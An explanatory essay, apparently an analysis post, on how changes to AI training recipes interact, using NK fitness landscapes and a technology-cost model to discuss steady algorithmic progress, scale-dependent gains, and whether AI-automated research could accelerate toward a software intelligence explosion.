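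With K = 0 there is only one peak, and every helpful change leads toward it. With K = N − 1, changing any part replaces the whole score with a new random one. *From Royal Road to Epistatic Road for Variable Length Evolution Algorithm* (2007) gives the expected number of local peaks in this case as 2^N/(N + 1), which is about 50,000 for 20 changes. According to *Models of Extinction*, the search also stops after fewer steps as K rises, typically at a lower peak.

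The arrangement of the interactions matters as well as their number. *Universality classes of interaction structures for NK fitness landscapes* (Hwang, Schmiegelt and colleagues, 2017) discusses a version in which the parts are divided into blocks and interact only within their own block. A researcher who knows the blocks can test every combination within each one, then put the best combination from each block together. The table applies this method to 20 changes. The number of tests excludes one run of the baseline.

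| Changes per block | K | Expected local peaks | Tests needed to find the best recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 20 |
| 2 | 1 | 18 | 30 |
| 4 | 3 | 336 | 75 |
| 20 | 19 | 49,932 | 1,048,575 |

With four changes per block, a search that ignores the blocks could stop at any of hundreds of peaks, but 75 well-chosen tests are enough to find the best recipe. Training recipes seem to have some of this structure. In the ImageNet recipes, the best weight decay depended heavily on the other regularizers, while most of Jordan's CIFAR-10 changes saved about as many epochs in the final recipe as in an early one. Someone building a recipe would still have to find out which changes belong to the same block.

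### Which interactions trap a search

Overlap between two changes doesn't trap a search, because the second change still adds something. *Statistical Physics of Evolutionary Trajectories on Fitness Landscapes* (2013) distinguishes such diminishing returns from interactions that turn a gain into a loss. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (2026) cites a proof that, when every change has some effect, a landscape can have several peaks only if two changes reverse each other's effects somewhere in it. Such reversals don't always create a second peak.

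The earlier example of interference contains such a reversal. The baseline scores 60, A alone 64, B alone 63, and both together 62. Each change improves the baseline but lowers the score when added to the other, so A alone and B alone are both peaks. A search that tries B first stops at 63, because adding A or removing B would lower the score. If two changes hurt separately but help together, the search stays at the baseline.

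Testing several changes at once can solve both problems. Twenty changes form only 190 pairs, so a researcher can test every pair on a small model, including swaps such as A for B. Testing pairs can still miss three changes that work only as a group, but there are only 1,140 groups of three to test.

Most changes in real recipes also have an adjustable strength, unlike those in the NK model. In ResNet-50, for example, lowering the weight decay made dropout useful. Retuning after each addition will therefore lead to fewer of these reversals than only switching parts on and off.

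### Why steady progress doesn't require the best combination

For progress to continue, next year's recipe only has to beat this year's. A company whose recipe is 20% less efficient than the best possible combination of known changes can still improve it every year. If no known change improves a recipe, progress can resume once someone invents one that does.

Mathematical results on the NK model support the distinction between finding the best recipe and finding a better one. *On the Fitness Landscape in the NK Model* (Chen and Tang, 2025) analyzes large systems in which each part interacts with a fixed share of the others. Paths that stay close to the highest possible score become impossible in these systems, but if the share is small enough, a path that stays at a given lower score very probably exists.

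A search can also keep improving for a very long time without reaching a peak. *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (2013) shows that when K is 2 or more, some landscapes have starting points from which every improving path is exponentially long. This removes one reason to think progress must stop, but doesn't show that the steps will stay large enough to matter.

### Does each gain have to survive?

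Many gains shrink or disappear when later improvements are added. Double Q-learning helped DQN but hardly mattered in Rainbow, and Kimi K3 removed two components that had produced its own earlier record. The third premise is therefore false as stated.

However, progress can be steady even if gains don't fully stack, though it will be slower than a list of published gains would suggest. If builders keep only changes that improve the full recipe, an old part can become redundant without making the recipe worse, but the part that replaces it adds less than its published gain. Suppose an old technique gives a 1.5x speedup and a new one does the same job with a 1.6x speedup. Multiplying the published gains suggests a total speedup of 2.4x, but replacing the old technique with the new one raises the total only from 1.5x to 1.6x, a 1.07x improvement.

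### From small models to large ones

Searching for improvements takes little compute only on small models, and results on them can mislead in both directions. Writing for Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, Anson Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many changes "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Ho adds that other methods, such as reinforcement learning for reasoning, would probably have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. A search on small models would have rejected these methods.

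Small tests can still be useful if they only narrow down which changes to test on larger models. Karpathy's agent searched on a small model, and he then needed far fewer runs to check the successful changes together on a larger one. A company can repeat this at several sizes, dropping more changes at each one. This filters out changes that help only small models, though it requires some large training runs. It also misses changes that fail on small models but would help large ones, so a company has to choose some ideas for large tests based on something else, such as theory or how their gains grow with size.

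### How interactions slow the search

To keep progress steady, researchers also have to replace the gains they have used up. Some kinds of gain have a clear limit, and Byrnes points out that code can't use more than 100% of a chip's computing power and that numbers can't take up less than one bit. A reader listed the share of peak computing power that large training runs actually used, which was 30% for a 2019 system, 46% for Google's PaLM in 2022 and 39% for Meta's Llama 4 in 2025. Engineers did a great deal of optimization in that time, but new hardware kept creating new problems, and much of the work only restored efficiency lost to the difficulty of coordinating more and faster chips.

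For gains without such a limit, a model of industrial technology shows how interactions affect the rate. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, consider a design with n components, each of which has a cost. Changing one component affects d components, counting itself. Innovation repeats four steps:

1. Pick a component at random.
2. Find the d components that it affects.
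3. Draw a new random cost for each of them.
4. Keep the new costs if their sum is lower than before.

Suppose first that d = 1 and new costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A component with cost c improves with probability c, and a successful attempt halves its cost on average. The expected fall per attempt is therefore c²/2, and solving this gives a cost that falls roughly as 1/t after t attempts. When d is larger, several new costs have to be low together, which happens less often as the design gets better. The general result is

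c(t) = c(0) · (t/t₀ + 1)^(−1/(γd))

The constant t₀ sets how long the cost takes to start falling at its long-run rate. The exponent γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single component. The table uses γ = 1 and gives the long-run behavior.

| Components affected by each change (d) | Cost after twice as many attempts | Attempts needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 times as many |
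| 3 | 79% | 8 times as many |
| 10 | 93% | 1,024 times as many |

Interactions slow this search but don't stop it. The number of components doesn't affect the long-run exponent, so a large design can improve as fast as a small one if its parts are equally independent. In many industries, costs fall by about 20% each time total production doubles, which corresponds to a γd of about 3.

In this model, progress is steady from year to year only if the total number of attempts grows exponentially. If γd = 3 and the total doubles every year, the cost falls by 21% a year. If the number of attempts is instead the same every year, the cost takes until about year 8 to fall to half its year-1 level and until year 64 to halve again.

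If some components affect more parts than others do, the ones that are hardest to improve eventually make up most of the cost. Progress then comes in large steps separated by long waits. McNerney and colleagues therefore predict smoother progress for designs whose components have similar numbers of connections.

Several assumptions fit training recipes poorly:

- **Costs add across components.** This suits the time of a training step, which is partly a sum of the times for different calculations. It doesn't suit compute-equivalent gains, which multiply when they are independent.
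- **New designs are random.** Researchers learn from earlier attempts, and McNerney and colleagues expect an intelligent designer to do better than their model.
- **The connections stay the same.** Replacing the LSTM with the Transformer changed which parts exist and how they affect one another.
- **Costs can approach zero.** The limits on optimization show that some training costs can't.

Every attempt in the model is also an exact measurement, but real training runs are noisy, and large ones cost far more than small ones. Researchers can't easily measure γ on its own either. The formula is more useful for explaining why interactions slow progress than for forecasting the efficiency of AI training.

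### A few large changes instead of many small ones

A few scale-dependent improvements can also produce a smooth record of progress. Gundlach and colleagues attributed 88% of the 2023 efficiency gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two such improvements.

Forethought uses the same study to compare progress with and without growth in compute. It estimates that from 2017 to 2025, efficiency rose 21,400x at the compute budgets of leading models, doubling about every 7 months, but only 155x at a fixed 10^18 FLOPs, doubling about every 13 months. Almost all of the 155x gain came from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, so the many smaller changes contributed little to it.

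Ho finds this account plausible but incomplete. The experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOPs, and the estimates for leading models require extrapolating about five orders of magnitude further. Better data more easily explains why AI improved during a year when training compute grew little. Ho thinks most progress in training software may come from data, such as text written by stronger models. His best guess is that all software improvements together cut the compute needed for a given capability by about 10x a year, with an 80% range of 2x to 50x.

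If Ho is right about data, many small improvements could still matter, but more of them would come from choosing and creating training examples than from changing the architecture or the optimizer. Byrnes also treats changes such as reasoning and the use of images separately, because they give models new abilities that efficiency estimates don't capture well. A reader objected that reasoning can count as an efficiency gain, since a small model trained to reason can match a larger one without that training. The share of progress that comes from a few large changes therefore depends partly on which changes people count.

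### What this means if compute stops growing

These accounts matter for a debate about a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems that do AI research improve their own software faster and faster without more computing power. The main question is how much efficiency rises with research effort. If doubling all the research done so far multiplies efficiency by 2^r, progress accelerates when r is above 1 and slows when it is below 1. Ho reports that published estimates of r are very uncertain and lie on both sides of 1.

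In the model of McNerney and colleagues, 1/(γd) plays the same role as r if attempts measure research effort. In industry, 1/(γd) is typically about a third. Progress would accelerate only if γd were below 1, so strong interactions between the parts of a recipe would make an explosion less likely. The comparison is loose because industrial studies usually count units produced instead of research effort.

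Scale-dependent improvements can be evidence for or against rapid progress at fixed compute. They are evidence against it because past progress would have been slower without larger training runs. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) estimates that progress might be half as fast if training compute stayed constant, which would halve r. An r of 1.6, for example, would fall to 0.8, and progress would slow instead of accelerating. It also argues that a data shortage would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it.

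Larger training runs may make entirely new improvements worthwhile, which could count in favor of steady progress. Forethought imagines companies reaching 10^32 FLOPs before automated research takes off. The automated researchers could then find methods that were useless at 10^27, so the slow rate at today's fixed compute would be a poor guide. Nobody has measured this effect, while the slower rate at fixed compute has at least some experimental support, so the slower rate is the stronger consideration for now.

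Forethought concludes that a cap on the size of training runs would hold back AI for longer than earlier estimates of algorithmic progress suggest. It also concludes that slowing research on algorithms while continuing to enlarge training runs would work less well, because bigger runs make scale-dependent improvements easier to notice. For example, even a badly built Transformer would clearly beat an LSTM today.

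### Does automated research change the rate?

AI systems now do part of the research at the companies that build them, but the evidence on the overall rate of progress is mixed. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a Google safety report from October, finds that AI had automated some parts of the work, with humans still involved. It finds no significant acceleration of AI research and development as a whole, and Google's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate.

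METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reached a different result for Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) explains that the estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4x when the analysis includes other companies' models.

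METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used METR's figures in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to estimate that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by 1.7x. This is 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 is about 1.74). They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. That forecast depends on both the 1.7x estimate and further acceleration.

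Google's position may also have changed. In a late November interview, weeks after the safety report, Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

The two statements don't necessarily conflict. If improvements become harder to find, a company needs more and more research to keep progress steady, and AI may be doing the additional research. A steady trend therefore doesn't show that automation has no effect. To measure the effect, a company would have to estimate how fast it would have progressed without AI assistance.

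### Faster discovery and better stacking

AI can speed up progress by testing more ideas or by combining them better. These two routes could have very different long-run effects, but overall rates such as METR's 2x don't separate them.

Suppose total attempts double every year and γd is 3, so efficiency grows 1.26x a year. AI agents then double the number of tests a company can run, after which that number grows at its old rate. The company's recipe eventually becomes 1.26x better than it would otherwise have been, which is a one-year lead, but its yearly growth returns to 1.26x. If researchers instead reduced γd from 3 to 2 by making the parts of the recipe more independent, efficiency would grow 1.41x a year for as long as attempts kept doubling.

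More tests could bring a lasting acceleration if each improvement made the AI researchers better or cheaper, so that the number of attempts grew faster and faster. This feedback loop, which is behind the software intelligence explosion, could occur even if AI never got better at stacking improvements.

Prime Intellect's results suggest that newer models are also better at combining changes, since the strongest ones removed redundant parts and tested changes in pairs. A company could measure this skill directly by giving human researchers and AI agents the same list of tested changes and the same number of training runs, then comparing their best recipes. To measure discovery, it could give both groups the same starting recipe and the same amount of compute, then count the new changes each finds that still help when someone else repeats the test.
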